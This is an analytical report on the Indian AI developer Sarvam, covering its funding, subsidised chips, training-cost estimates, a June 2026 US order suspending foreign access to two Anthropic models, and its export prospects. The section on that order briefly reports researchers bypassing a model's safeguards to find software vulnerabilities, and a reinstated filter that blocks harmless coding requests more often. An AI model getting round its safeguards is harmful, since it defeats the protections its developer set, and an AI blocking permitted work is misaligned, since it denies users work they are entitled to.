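HCLTech said in its filing that its $150 million investment will let it develop language models for particular industries and clients around the world, and offer sovereign AI to governments and regulated companies. A consultancy that builds on a cheap model can keep more of what the client pays. The investment is about 1% of HCLTech's annual revenue of $14.8 billion, so a few large contracts could justify it even if Sarvam's shares never rose. HCLTech also plans to own a data centre that would run Sarvam's models, which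 could let it earn money from Sarvam's growth.

Sarvam mostly gets NVIDIA's chips through cloud companies, so some of the $25 million will return to NVIDIA when those companies order more. But the sum is too small to create much demand. At $2.50 per chip per hour, it would pay for renting 4,096 chips for about 100 days. NVIDIA may gain more from the publicity, because it presents Sarvam as a blueprint for other countries that want sovereign AI, and those countries would also need chips.

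### The government's chips

In April 2025, the IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam from 67 applicants as the first start-up it would support. Sarvam won six months' use of 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The Indian cloud company Yotta Data Services supplied the chips.

Published accounts disagree about how much of the cost of Sarvam's project the government paid. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. But unnamed sources in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* said developers of foundation models would get 100% and the 40% rate was for other work. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau put the support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, almost exactly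 the full cost. Another Press Information Bureau document says the IndiaAI Mission supports up to 25% of computing costs through a mix of grants and equity.

The government most likely covered the full ₹246.7 crore (about $26 million) and took shares for some or all of it. Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. The Economic Times expected them to become a stake of 1–2%, according to the Free Press Journal. At the August valuation, ₹246.7 crore would buy 1.7% of Sarvam, which is within that range. ₹98.68 crore would buy only 0.7%, so the debentures would have to convert at a large discount to reach 1%.

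On this reading, Sarvam paid for its chips with shares at roughly the market price, so "subsidy" overstates how generous the deal was. The deal was still valuable, because in April 2025 Sarvam had just finished a year with revenue of ₹1.5 crore, and few private investors would have given it $26 million of computing for under 2% of the company.

The head of the IndiaAI Mission said that models built with this support would be publicly available, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Sarvam has released the weights of both its 30B and 105B models.

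The chips were also cheap. Running 4,096 of them for six months takes about 18 million chip-hours, so the full bill works out to ₹137, or about $1.45, per chip-hour. Inc42 puts the rate elsewhere in the world at $2.30 to $3.

These machines certainly existed, because Sarvam trained its models on them. NVIDIA says the training ran across more than 4,096 H100s at Yotta, and that doubling the number of chips nearly doubled the speed. It also says that Sarvam's earlier clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, and that expensive chips often sat idle while slower processors prepared the data. As a supplier, NVIDIA has a motive to criticize the old clusters, but both problems are common in large training runs.

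Kanchwala says Sarvam now also has access to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, but the number does not appear to be public. Sarvam can also rent more chips from cloud companies, and NVIDIA names Yotta, L&T and E2E Networks as ones expanding in India. Renting suits a developer that needs thousands of chips for three months and far fewer afterwards. But the price could rise, or someone else could have booked the chips when Sarvam needs them.

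### Plans for data centres

Sarvam has signed agreements for far more computing power than it has used so far.

| Agreement | Date | Planned size | Planned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam and Tamil Nadu | 13 January 2026 | 20 MW | ₹10,000 crore (about $1.1 billion) |
| Sarvam and Odisha | 6 February 2026 | 50 MW, about 25,000 chips | $2.3 billion |
| HCLTech, Sarvam and Odisha | July 2026 | Undisclosed | ₹14,257 crore (about $1.5 billion) |

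All three are memoranda of understanding, which state the parties' intentions but usually don't commit anyone to spending money. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Announces Sovereign AI Partnerships with Indian States* describes the projects in both states as plans. The 25,000 chips planned for Odisha (India TV, 2026) would be six times as many as Sarvam used at Yotta. Each chip would need about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the Tamil Nadu site could power about 10,000.

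Press accounts also differ on who would pay for the Tamil Nadu site. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Tamil Nadu, Sarvam AI sign Rs 10,000 crore MoU*, describes the project as one of India's largest state-led investments in AI. But Sivapriyan, in *Sarvam AI to invest Rs 10k crore for Sovereign AI Park*, reports that Sarvam would invest the money. Sarvam can't cover that from its own funds, because it has raised about ₹3,300 crore in total since 2023. It would need lenders, partners or the state to provide most of the money, and they will want to know who will rent the chips.

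Odisha's plan became more credible in July, when a company with large profits joined it. HCLTech (2026) said it would build its first AI data centre in the state's planned Sovereign AI Park, with Sarvam and the state as partners. The planned cost, which includes financial help from the state, is nearly equal to investors' valuation of Sarvam. Ten days earlier, HCLTech (2026) had announced an investment of up to ₹3,500 crore in AI data centres, which could grow to 50 MW. If all of that goes to Odisha, it will cover a quarter of the cost. HCLTech has not said where the rest will come from, and BTW Media notes that the construction timetable is also undisclosed.

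So Sarvam will have to train its trillion-parameter model on rented or subsidised chips to finish anywhere near its deadline. The data centres might help with the next model.

### What a training run costs

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, against two for inference, because the software must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as inference does. The number of operations in a training run is therefore about

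6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Sarvam AI says its 105B model has 10.3 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 12 trillion tokens.

1. **Operations.** 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion is about 7.4 × 10²³.
2. **Chip-hours.** An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another. Assume they manage 30% of the peak, or 300 trillion. The run then takes about 690,000 chip-hours.
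3. **Cost.** At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $1.7 million. At the ₹137 that the IndiaAI Mission's chips cost, it is about $1 million.

With 4,096 chips, the run would take a week.

The method behind these figures, which may seem too low, gives roughly the right answer for DeepSeek's V3, whose developer published its chip-hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

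The larger uncertainty is how much computing is needed beyond the final run. The 30B model would have needed another 210,000 chip-hours, bringing the total for the two models to about 900,000. The government allocated 18 million, 20 times as much. Some of the difference must have gone on speech and vision models, small experiments, failed runs, generating synthetic text and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes huge numbers of attempted answers. Some chips may also have stood idle. Sarvam may have used fewer chip-hours than it was offered, so 20 is best treated as an upper limit on how much computing a whole project uses relative to its final run. A more efficient project might need five times the final run.

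The number of active parameters in the trillion-parameter model is unknown, so the table includes two possible designs. Both assume the same chips, speed and price as before, and 20 trillion training tokens, because developers usually train larger models on more data.

| Model | Active parameters | Final run | Whole project at 5 times | Whole project at 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | $1.7 million | $9 million | $34 million |
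| Trillion, 3% active | 30 billion | $8 million | $42 million | $167 million |
| Trillion, 10% active | 100 billion | $28 million | $139 million | $556 million |

Sarvam can afford the final run of either design several times over. It can afford the whole project in every case except the last, which would cost nearly twice what it raised in 2026. The multiple of 20 is probably too high for a model this large, because researchers do most of their experiments on small models, and the cost of those experiments doesn't rise with the size of the final model. The cost of failed runs and reinforcement learning does rise with it. Using twice as many tokens would double costs, and newer chips could lower them.

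Time could be a tighter limit than money. On 4,096 H100s, the final run would take 34 days for the smaller design and 113 days for the larger. Kumar set the February 2027 target at a business summit, according to The Mainstream's *Sarvam AI plans India’s first 1-trillion-parameter AI model*. To meet it, the longer run would have had to start by early November, not counting the time needed for reinforcement learning afterwards. At the end of October, Business Standard expected the launch within six months, which would allow about two more months.

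BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, provides another check on the estimate. It also wants to train a trillion-parameter model, and has secured ₹1,000 crore (about $106 million) and 13,640 chips, according to Analytics India Magazine. At ₹137 per chip-hour, that money would rent all the chips for about seven months, or 73 million chip-hours. The final run of the larger design needs about 11 million. Some of the money will presumably go on data and staff, but the budget still leaves room for a lot of mistakes. Sarvam is trying to do the same thing while running a business, and its first allocation had less than a third as many chips.

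### Whether Sarvam is underfunded

TelecomLive's *Sarvam’s rise spotlights next AI challenge* contrasts Sarvam's $234 million with the $7.4 billion DeepSeek reportedly raised around the same time. DeepSeek's reported sum is 24 times all the funding Sarvam announced in 2026, including the August extension. Basis Point Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* also finds the $234 million unimpressive, and adds that countries pursuing sovereign AI end up depending on resources they do not fully control.

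Sarvam is rich by Indian standards. Tracxn found that all the other Indian-language AI companies together raised $54 million in 2026. Money for AI was already short across India in 2024, when Indian AI start-ups raised $780.5 million in venture funding and American ones raised $97 billion, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. A Bengaluru company that wants several billion dollars will probably have to raise most of it abroad.

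DeepSeek's experience only partly supports the usual reply that good engineers can train a model for much less. Keshavdev (2025), in *A Bold Bet for AI Sovereignty*, cites DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 in two months for under $6 million. The estimate above supports that figure, but only as the cost of a final run, and DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek has now reportedly raised $7.4 billion, which suggests that it did not expect clever engineering to be enough for its next models. Sarvam also acknowledges in its account of the 105B that other laboratories train their newest models with significantly larger clusters and budgets, and it compares its own model with older ones.

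A better reply is that Sarvam doesn't need to match DeepSeek. It competes on localisation and deployment, as Dhruvaraj points out, and most of its customers want phone calls handled well in languages such as Marathi. A model the size of the 105B is big enough for that. Even at the highest multiple, Sarvam could develop a new one every year for about a tenth of what it raised in 2026. The underfunding objection would mostly fail if Sarvam stuck to this narrower target.

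Sarvam told investors that their money would pay for a frontier model for agents, coding and cybersecurity, where customers can compare it with the best models in the world. The objection that Sarvam has too little money is much stronger for this goal than for a narrower one. Sarvam can very probably afford to train a trillion-parameter model, but not as often as its rivals can. At $139 million a project, its 2026 funding would pay for two, with little left for anything else, while DeepSeek's would pay for more than fifty. Rivals with that much money can try more ideas and more easily abandon a training run that goes badly.

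Renting 4,096 chips all year at $2.50 an hour each would cost Sarvam about $90 million. Employing 700 people at an average of ₹4 million a year each would add about $30 million. On these assumptions, the money raised in 2026 would last a little over two and a half years. Sales would make it last longer, but FY26 revenue would have covered only about two weeks of these costs. Renting the 25,000 chips planned for Odisha would cost nearly $550 million a year, more than Sarvam has raised in its history. It could therefore use a data centre of that size only if customers or the government paid for most of the chips.

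## Whether owning the AI is worth paying for

Sarvam tells customers to own their AI rather than rent it. A voice agent normally works the same either way, so ownership is mostly insurance, and its value depends on what is likely to go wrong. The best recent test of that value came in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced American models.

### The American order of 12 June

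Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through the Project Glasswing programme.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

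Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Reuters saw a copy and reported on it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which the Miami Herald published. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

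On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed under restriction (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement on 30 June (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune, 2026).

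The order may not have been lawful. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, and the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything by answering a prompt from abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). These legal doubts don't help customers much, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it.

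### The effect in India

The letter arrived just before 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes Indian developers and companies losing Claude's best models overnight, in Anthropic's second-largest market. But the Hindu BusinessLine article *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) found no direct impact yet on Indian organisations. Both accounts are plausible, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it yet, and those using older Claude models were unaffected.

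The political effect was much larger. Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys finance chief, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5.3 billion) a year, nearly five times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones.

Indian officials asked the US to guarantee reliable access to its AI technology. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, as saying "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in technology that India was expected to build on. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that the US assured Krishnan it would not cut off access once it had granted it. The assurance has some value, but this is only one side's account of the conversation, and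 the assurance does not cover models that the US has yet to approve. Krishnan also said that a country needs at least three or four trusted sources of any important technology.

Meanwhile the ministry had begun testing critical government software with other models, which Krishnan described as 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Gupta (2026) writes in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Indian companies were considering open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, running on servers in India. Gupta also writes that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. Lutnick's statement contradicts this, but India was no better off in practice, because Anthropic and the US government were still working out which foreign partners could have the model.

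These events are better evidence for owning advanced AI than for owning the models used in routine work. A voice agent can remind a borrower about an instalment without Fable 5, so a bank using a cheaper model for this would not have been affected by the order. The order did affect advanced cybersecurity work, where India had no equal substitute, including from Sarvam, which still hopes to provide one with its trillion-parameter model.

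### Smaller changes to a rented model

A supplier can also change a rented model without withdrawing it. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and admitted that this hurt it with customers. When the model came back in July, it had a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, but a bank that had tested and approved the June version would have had to test it again.

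A bank with its own copy of a model decides when to change it and keeps any version it trains further on its own records. If it adapts a closed model on a supplier's servers, it usually can't take the result elsewhere. The control that comes with owning a copy may be the most practical meaning of Sarvam's "value loops", and it matters even if the US government never sends another letter.

How much control a Sarvam customer gets depends on which version it buys. Sarvam offers its own cloud, a private cloud that it manages inside the customer's security perimeter, and installation on the customer's premises. A customer that uses Sarvam's own cloud is still renting, though from an Indian company. The private cloud could run on an American company's cloud, which could be subject to an American order. The customer has the machines in its own possession only if it chooses installation on its premises.

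### A bank that runs its own model

Suppose an Indian bank downloads Sarvam's 105B model and runs it on its own servers. It still depends on other people for six things.

- The weights are a file on the bank's disks. The developer can take down the download page, but can't delete the bank's copy. If the bank keeps a backup, it may never notice. The licence matters too: Apache 2.0, which Sarvam chose for its Prism model, grants a permanent right to use the work.
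- The servers will run for years if the bank owns them and the building. Their manufacturer could refuse to supply parts, which the bank would notice at the first breakdown it could not repair, probably months later. A landlord or hosting company could cut off rented machines the same day.
- The chips almost certainly come from NVIDIA. The US government could stop new ones from reaching India, but those already installed would go on working. If the bank has ten in use and two spares, and one fails each year, it will run short in the third year. It would notice much sooner if it wanted to expand.
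- Supporting software includes the driver that lets a server use its chips, the program that runs the model, and the platform that connects it to the bank's records. NVIDIA could stop updating the driver, and Sarvam the platform. The bank would notice when someone found a serious security flaw, perhaps within weeks. Software that checks its licence over the internet could stop within a day, so the bank should rule that out before it signs.
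- Engineers can resign, or their employer can withdraw them. The bank would find out the first time something broke that its own staff could not fix, which could also be within weeks.
- Later versions depend on the developer, who can stop making them or stop publishing the weights. The bank would notice gradually, as other banks' agents got better. Sarvam's 105B model has improved so much since February that a bank stuck with the first version would already be far behind.

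Ownership mostly gives a customer more time to react. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas a bank with its own machines and sensible contracts would have had weeks or months, and this interruption lasted only 18 days. Ownership also protects the bank if Sarvam runs out of money or is sold to a company with other plans. For an Indian bank, such trouble at Sarvam may be more likely than an American order against a cheap language model.

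### What the insurance costs

The cheapest protection is a second supplier. On 12 June a company using Fable 5 could have moved its work to an older Claude model, or to one from Google or OpenAI. It would have needed software to switch between models and tests showing that the substitute worked, but no chips of its own.

A private fallback costs more. Suppose a bank's agent handles 10,000 five-minute calls a day, and the bank keeps two chips in reserve, one for the language model and one for speech. Renting them from an Indian cloud company at ₹190 an hour would cost ₹3.3 million a year, and an engineer to look after them another ₹4 million, for a total of ₹7.3 million, or about $78,000. An 18-day interruption would affect 180,000 calls, so if one happens every ten years, the fallback costs about ₹410 for each call it saves. A lender might pay that for a call that brings in an overdue instalment,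 but not for a routine reminder. If the bank already has a second supplier, its own fallback will save few calls, each at a much higher cost.

Owning the model makes more financial sense if the bank uses it every day, because the chips are then used for paid work and the staff know the system works. Eda makes a similar point in ThePrint: "A sovereign capability nobody uses is not sovereignty." A model that a company had endorsed but never connected to its systems would have been no help on the morning of 13 June.

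### American chips and American investors

Sarvam depends on America too. It relies on NVIDIA's chips and networking equipment, and NVIDIA is now a small shareholder. Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) includes the argument that countries that don't make their own graphics processors will remain exposed.

That is right about future models. The US considers chip exports case by case, and approvals that used to take weeks now take months, according to Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation*. The Commerce Department has also regularly restricted chip sales to China with the same kind of private letter it sent Anthropic, according to another Just Security article. A similar letter about India could delay Sarvam's next training run, but it would not stop the models that customers already have.

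The US has also tried to control some models that other countries train on American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted open weights and covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training Sarvam's 105B model took less than a hundredth of that, so its present models would have been well outside the rule. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A future American government could still set a lower limit.

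The American investors are less of a problem. They hold minority stakes and cannot switch off a server in, say, a Mumbai bank. Their main influence is over Sarvam's next funding round. If the US government barred them from investing in Sarvam, as it already does with some Chinese AI companies, Sarvam would have to raise the money elsewhere.

### Foreign models on Indian machines

Sarvam has more trouble answering the objection that a foreign open-weight model would survive a switch-off just as well. If the bank replaced the 105B model with Google's Gemma or a Chinese model, its six dependencies would hardly change. Some of these models also did better than Sarvam's earlier ones in independent tests. Jaspreet Bindra, the adviser who wants Indian applications on Indian models, told Gupta that Chinese models could cost much less to run on domestic infrastructure, but that Washington might read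 wide adoption of them as a geopolitical signal. A bank might avoid Chinese models for that reason, but the concern would not apply to Gemma.

Having the weights and the machines protects the bank, and the developer's nationality adds little. Nationality matters more to a country that wants people at home who can train the next model, which is Kumar's argument. Having those people benefits India as a whole, so a bank has little reason to pay extra for it.

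American suppliers also offer to keep data in India. In July 2025, the month Sreedharan took over its Indian cloud business, Google said it would process requests to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model in India. Microsoft has offered to do the same for its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI has offered to store business customers' data there. These arrangements help companies follow rules on where data must stay, and can shorten delays.

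Anthropic would have had to cut off Indian users on 12 June even if its models had run on servers in India. The order required a licence for access by any foreign person worldwide, and even for a transfer within a country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

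Google has a better answer, because it also sells Gemini for use on a customer's own machines, including machines with no internet connection. Nobody could switch that copy off from Washington in 90 minutes, but an order could still stop Google from updating or repairing it. The bank would also lose the right to use it when the contract ended. A bank that accepts those limits can get much of what Sarvam offers from Google, which is a richer company.

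### What Indian rules require

Indian rules are stricter about where data is stored than about who controls the AI. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered banks and payment companies to store payment data only in India. The rule covers the full details of a transaction, but for a cross-border payment, a company may also keep a copy of the foreign part abroad. A company may process a payment abroad if it brings the data back to India and deletes the foreign copy within a day. An American cloud company with a data centre in Mumbai can meet these requirements, so the rule gives Sarvam no advantage over Google.

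The Reserve Bank's rules on outsourcing are closer to Sarvam's argument. A bank stays responsible for work it hands to a supplier, and must have a plan for leaving that supplier. Running a model on the bank's own servers would be a good plan, but so would a tested contract with a second supplier.

Government buying rules, which don't apply to private banks, help Sarvam more directly. Under India's public procurement order of 2017, a supplier with at least 50% local content can win work by matching the lowest bid, if its own bid was within 20% of the lowest. Local content is the share of value added in India, so imported chips lower Sarvam's share and its engineers' work raises it.

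### What an Indian supplier adds

To win a private bank's business, Sarvam has to offer better service. The June order covered foreign employees as well as foreign customers, so an American supplier's engineers in Bengaluru could have lost access to the model at the same time as the bank they were helping. Sarvam's engineers do not face that risk with Sarvam's models. They also know the product and have experience with callers who switch between languages, which should make the finished system better even if a rival's language model scores higher. But HCLTech, Infosys and TCS employ far more engineers in India, and any of them could install Gemma for the bank.

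Legal accountability is another advantage. A bank that downloads a free model usually gets no warranty and has nobody to sue if the model gives a borrower the wrong due date. A bank that buys from Sarvam has a contract it can enforce in an Indian court against a company whose management and staff are in India. But Sarvam is too small to easily compensate a large bank for a serious failure, so the bank should also insist on the right to keep running the system if Sarvam cannot.

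## Whether the business can sell outside India

Access to Indian courts and to engineers in Bengaluru matters much less to a bank in Frankfurt than to one in Mumbai. To become a global business, Sarvam has to offer the Frankfurt bank something else that wins it over, or find foreign customers who have more in common with its Indian customers.

### What "global" rests on so far

Sarvam does not appear to have announced any customers, sales offices or contracts outside India. In November it promised "products with global appeal", but Business Standard's list of Sreedharan's duties includes only types of customer and internal departments, with no foreign markets. The slogan "Building from India For the World" appears near the end of Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026), after a series of Indian deployments.

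Sarvam plans to open an office in San Francisco. It told ThePrint in June that the purpose was to attract research talent (*Built in India, served in India*, 2026). It had not set an opening date, and said it would still hire mostly in India. In the same interview, it described its customers as governments, defence, large developers and enterprises, and its AI as "built and served" in India.

Sarvam's partnerships with foreign companies don't necessarily bring it sales abroad. Microsoft, for example, has a partnership with Sarvam to develop an Indian-language model for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but the model's likely users are in India. Developers abroad may also be paying small amounts for Sarvam's API, but Sarvam has not published its revenue by country. A lack of proven foreign sales is no failing in a three-year-old company with a huge home market, but it means the case for a global Sarvam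 rests almost entirely on plans. The most developed of these depends on HCLTech.

### The route through HCLTech

HCLTech employs about 224,000 people and does most of its business in America and Europe, so it already has the foreign clients that Sarvam lacks. *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Sarvam's founders described a division of work based on "platforms rather than products". Sarvam builds the platforms, and HCLTech builds applications for particular industries on top of them and sells these to its own clients.

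Vijayakumar described the kind of system he has in mind to investment analysts, in HCLTech's *HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Applied to a German insurer that wants software to sort its claims, the route would probably work like this:

1. HCLTech's account team, which already runs some of the insurer's IT, learns that the insurer wants AI but won't let policyholders' records leave its control.
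2. Sarvam supplies a model and the platform that runs it.
3. HCLTech trains a small model further on the insurer's past claims and builds the claims software around it.
4. HCLTech installs the system in the insurer's data centre, or in a private section of a cloud. Vijayakumar calls this tier 1. Tier 2 is a frontier model from a company such as Anthropic, which the insurer's staff can reach only through a gateway that removes sensitive data, logs each request and controls the cost.
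5. HCLTech maintains the system, sends the insurer the bill and pays Sarvam its share.

HCLTech would almost certainly hold the customer relationship, because the insurer is its client and would sign the contract with HCLTech. The two companies have not disclosed how they would divide the revenue.

If Sarvam received $100,000 a year from each contract like this, it would need 48 of them to match its FY26 revenue. HCLTech's own AI software, AI Force, was running in 92 client accounts by July, so 48 contracts within a few years is plausible. Sarvam could reach that number without a foreign sales force.

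The drawback is that Sarvam would have little direct contact with the people using its models. The insurer's claims handlers would complain to HCLTech first, and HCLTech could replace the model at the next renewal without the handlers noticing much. Sarvam has also published the weights of its two main text models. Unless their licences prevent it, HCLTech could build on those weights without paying for each use, leaving Sarvam to charge for its platform, its engineers' help and early access to new versions.

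HCLTech may also be more interested in selling in India than in helping Sarvam sell abroad. Vijayakumar told the analysts that the investment "meaningfully opens up the Indian sovereign AI market for us". HCLTech's revenue in India had grown 16.9% in a year, compared with 2.9% in the United States and 0.1% in Europe. The company is large enough to pursue both aims, and its stock-exchange filing, as reported by Upstox, also mentions its "global client base". But it does not appear to have named a foreign client, or a finished product, that uses Sarvam's models.

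### HCLTech's partnership with Anthropic

On 12 October, four months after investing in Sarvam, HCLTech announced a "Global Premier Partnership" with Anthropic (HCLTech, 2026; Gandharv, *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit*, 2026).

| | Sarvam | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Financial tie | HCLTech bought about 10.5% in June; the August share issue reduced this to 9.95% | Terms undisclosed |
| Dedicated staff at HCLTech | No unit announced | A business unit and a centre of excellence, with forward-deployed engineers |
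| HCLTech products involved | Industry applications, not yet named | AI Force, the security products BigFix and AppScan, and others |
| Stated market | Governments and enterprises, in India and beyond | Enterprises worldwide |

Anthropic's arrangement is much better organised for selling abroad. HCLTech plans to put Claude into software that foreign clients already use, so some of them could get it without choosing a new supplier. Gandharv points out that HCLTech has given no release schedule or prices for these integrations, so this partnership is also partly a plan.

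HCLTech's shareholding gives it a reason to favour Sarvam. Suppose an HCLTech salesperson in Chicago can win a $1 million annual contract with either Sarvam's model or another supplier's. At HCLTech's recent operating margin of 18.2%, the contract earns it $182,000 a year whichever model it uses. If $100,000 a year goes to Sarvam, and investors value Sarvam at 20 times its revenue, Sarvam becomes worth $2 million more. HCLTech currently owns 9.95% of Sarvam, so its stake rises in value by about $199,000, a one-off gain that exceeds a year's profit on the contract.

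None of that gain reaches the salesperson, who is probably paid for signing contracts. The client in Chicago has heard of Claude but may not know Sarvam, so Claude is easier and safer to recommend. HCLTech could correct this by paying a higher commission on Sarvam deals or by setting up a dedicated Sarvam unit like the one it has for Anthropic. Sreedharan is well placed to ask for such a unit, because HCLTech created one for Google's Gemini Enterprise while he was running Google Cloud in India.

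HCLTech also has a competitive reason to promote Sarvam. Its larger Indian rival TCS agreed in June to train 50,000 employees to use Claude and to set up its own Anthropic unit, as Business Today (2026) reported. HCLTech can't stand out by offering a model that TCS also offers. A stake in a model developer is harder to copy, but it gives HCLTech an advantage only if clients want the developer's models.

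Vijayakumar's tiers would let HCLTech sell both suppliers' models to the same client, with a small private model from Sarvam for routine work and Claude for the hardest problems. This is sensible, and many large companies will probably use AI this way. But any good open-weight model can fill tier 1, including Google's Gemma. And Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, which it wants to sell for coding and cybersecurity, would belong in tier 2, where it would compete with Claude for the attention of the same HCLTech staff.

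### Sarvam Circle

Sarvam's partner programme, Sarvam Circle, could offer other ways into foreign markets, but Sarvam designed it for India. The company says partners are to take its technology to "every institution in the country".

AWS lists Sarvam's models on its marketplace, an online catalogue where companies buy software through their AWS account. Buyers get one bill and can often avoid the months it takes to approve a new supplier. Sarvam says its cloud partners also offer co-selling, in which salespeople from both companies pursue a customer together. AWS has customers in most countries, so selling through it could be the cheapest way for Sarvam to find out whether anyone abroad wants its models. However, the AWS executive who endorsed the programme is responsible for India and South Asia, and spoke of India's AI mission and AI builders.

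Sarvam says YCP India, part of a consultancy that works across Asia, helps clients choose where AI would be most valuable, designs solutions with Sarvam's staff, and then helps the clients' employees change how they work. YCP has long-standing clients in several countries, but the partnership covers enterprises in India. Extending it to YCP's offices elsewhere would be an obvious next step if Sarvam had a product to sell there.

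Among the partners Sarvam quotes, only HCLTech mentions customers "in India and beyond". MoEngage, an Indian-founded company whose marketing software is popular in many countries, might be just as useful for selling abroad. It plans to combine its customer data with Sarvam's voice agents so that brands can phone people with personalised offers. If this works in India, MoEngage could offer it to foreign brands in the same software, as long as the agents speak their customers' languages.

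### Which strengths carry over

Sarvam's work on Indian languages could be useful in neighbouring countries that share some of them, though it will do little for a customer in Germany. Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh, which has about 170 million people. Nepali is the main language of Nepal, and millions of Sri Lankans speak Tamil. The HP executive who endorsed Sarvam Circle is responsible for India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, so at least one partner already treats those three countries as a single territory. Sarvam would have to test its speech models again because accents and vocabulary differ across the borders, but it could build on its existing work.

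The Gulf may be an even easier market. More than three million Indians live in the United Arab Emirates alone, and many send money home. A bank or money-transfer company in Dubai that wants to answer their calls in Malayalam or Hindi needs almost exactly what Sarvam sells in India. These companies can also pay more than Indian customers.

Low prices are a weaker advantage in rich countries than they seem. The table compares the cost of a five-minute call, using the earlier estimate for an Indian call-centre worker. It assumes that a German worker costs an employer $4,000 a month for the same 5,000 minutes on the phone, and that a rival's voice agent costs 10 cents a minute.

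| | Human worker | Sarvam at ₹3 a minute | Rival at 10 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $0.27 | $0.16 | $0.50 |
| Germany | $4.00 | $0.16 | $0.50 |

In India the rival costs more than the worker it would replace, so whether an employer automates at all depends on Sarvam's price. In Germany both agents save most of the $4, and choosing Sarvam saves only another 34 cents. A German company would gladly pay that much more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes in German. Sarvam's prices matter most where wages are low, such as in Indonesia, Kenya or Bangladesh. In rich countries it could charge three times its Indian price and still match the rival, which would help pay for engineers there.

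Methods for languages with little data should be useful in those low-wage countries. Sarvam has learned to build tokenisers for scripts that other developers neglected, to recognise speech on bad phone lines and to follow callers who switch languages in mid-sentence. People in Manila mix Tagalog with English much as people in Mumbai mix Hindi with English. Sarvam would still need new recordings, but these need not be expensive. If a new language takes 2,000 hours of audio, each hour takes six hours to transcribe, and transcribers earn $5 an hour, the transcription costs $60,000. Google or a local start-up could afford that too.

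Private deployment is the easiest part of the business to take abroad, because a model that runs on one 96 GB card in Chennai will run on the same card in Nairobi. Governments that want to depend on neither America nor China may also like an Indian supplier, although the chips would still be American. Staffing is harder, because foreign customers would need engineers who live nearby or can get visas. HCLTech's foreign offices would help most with this.

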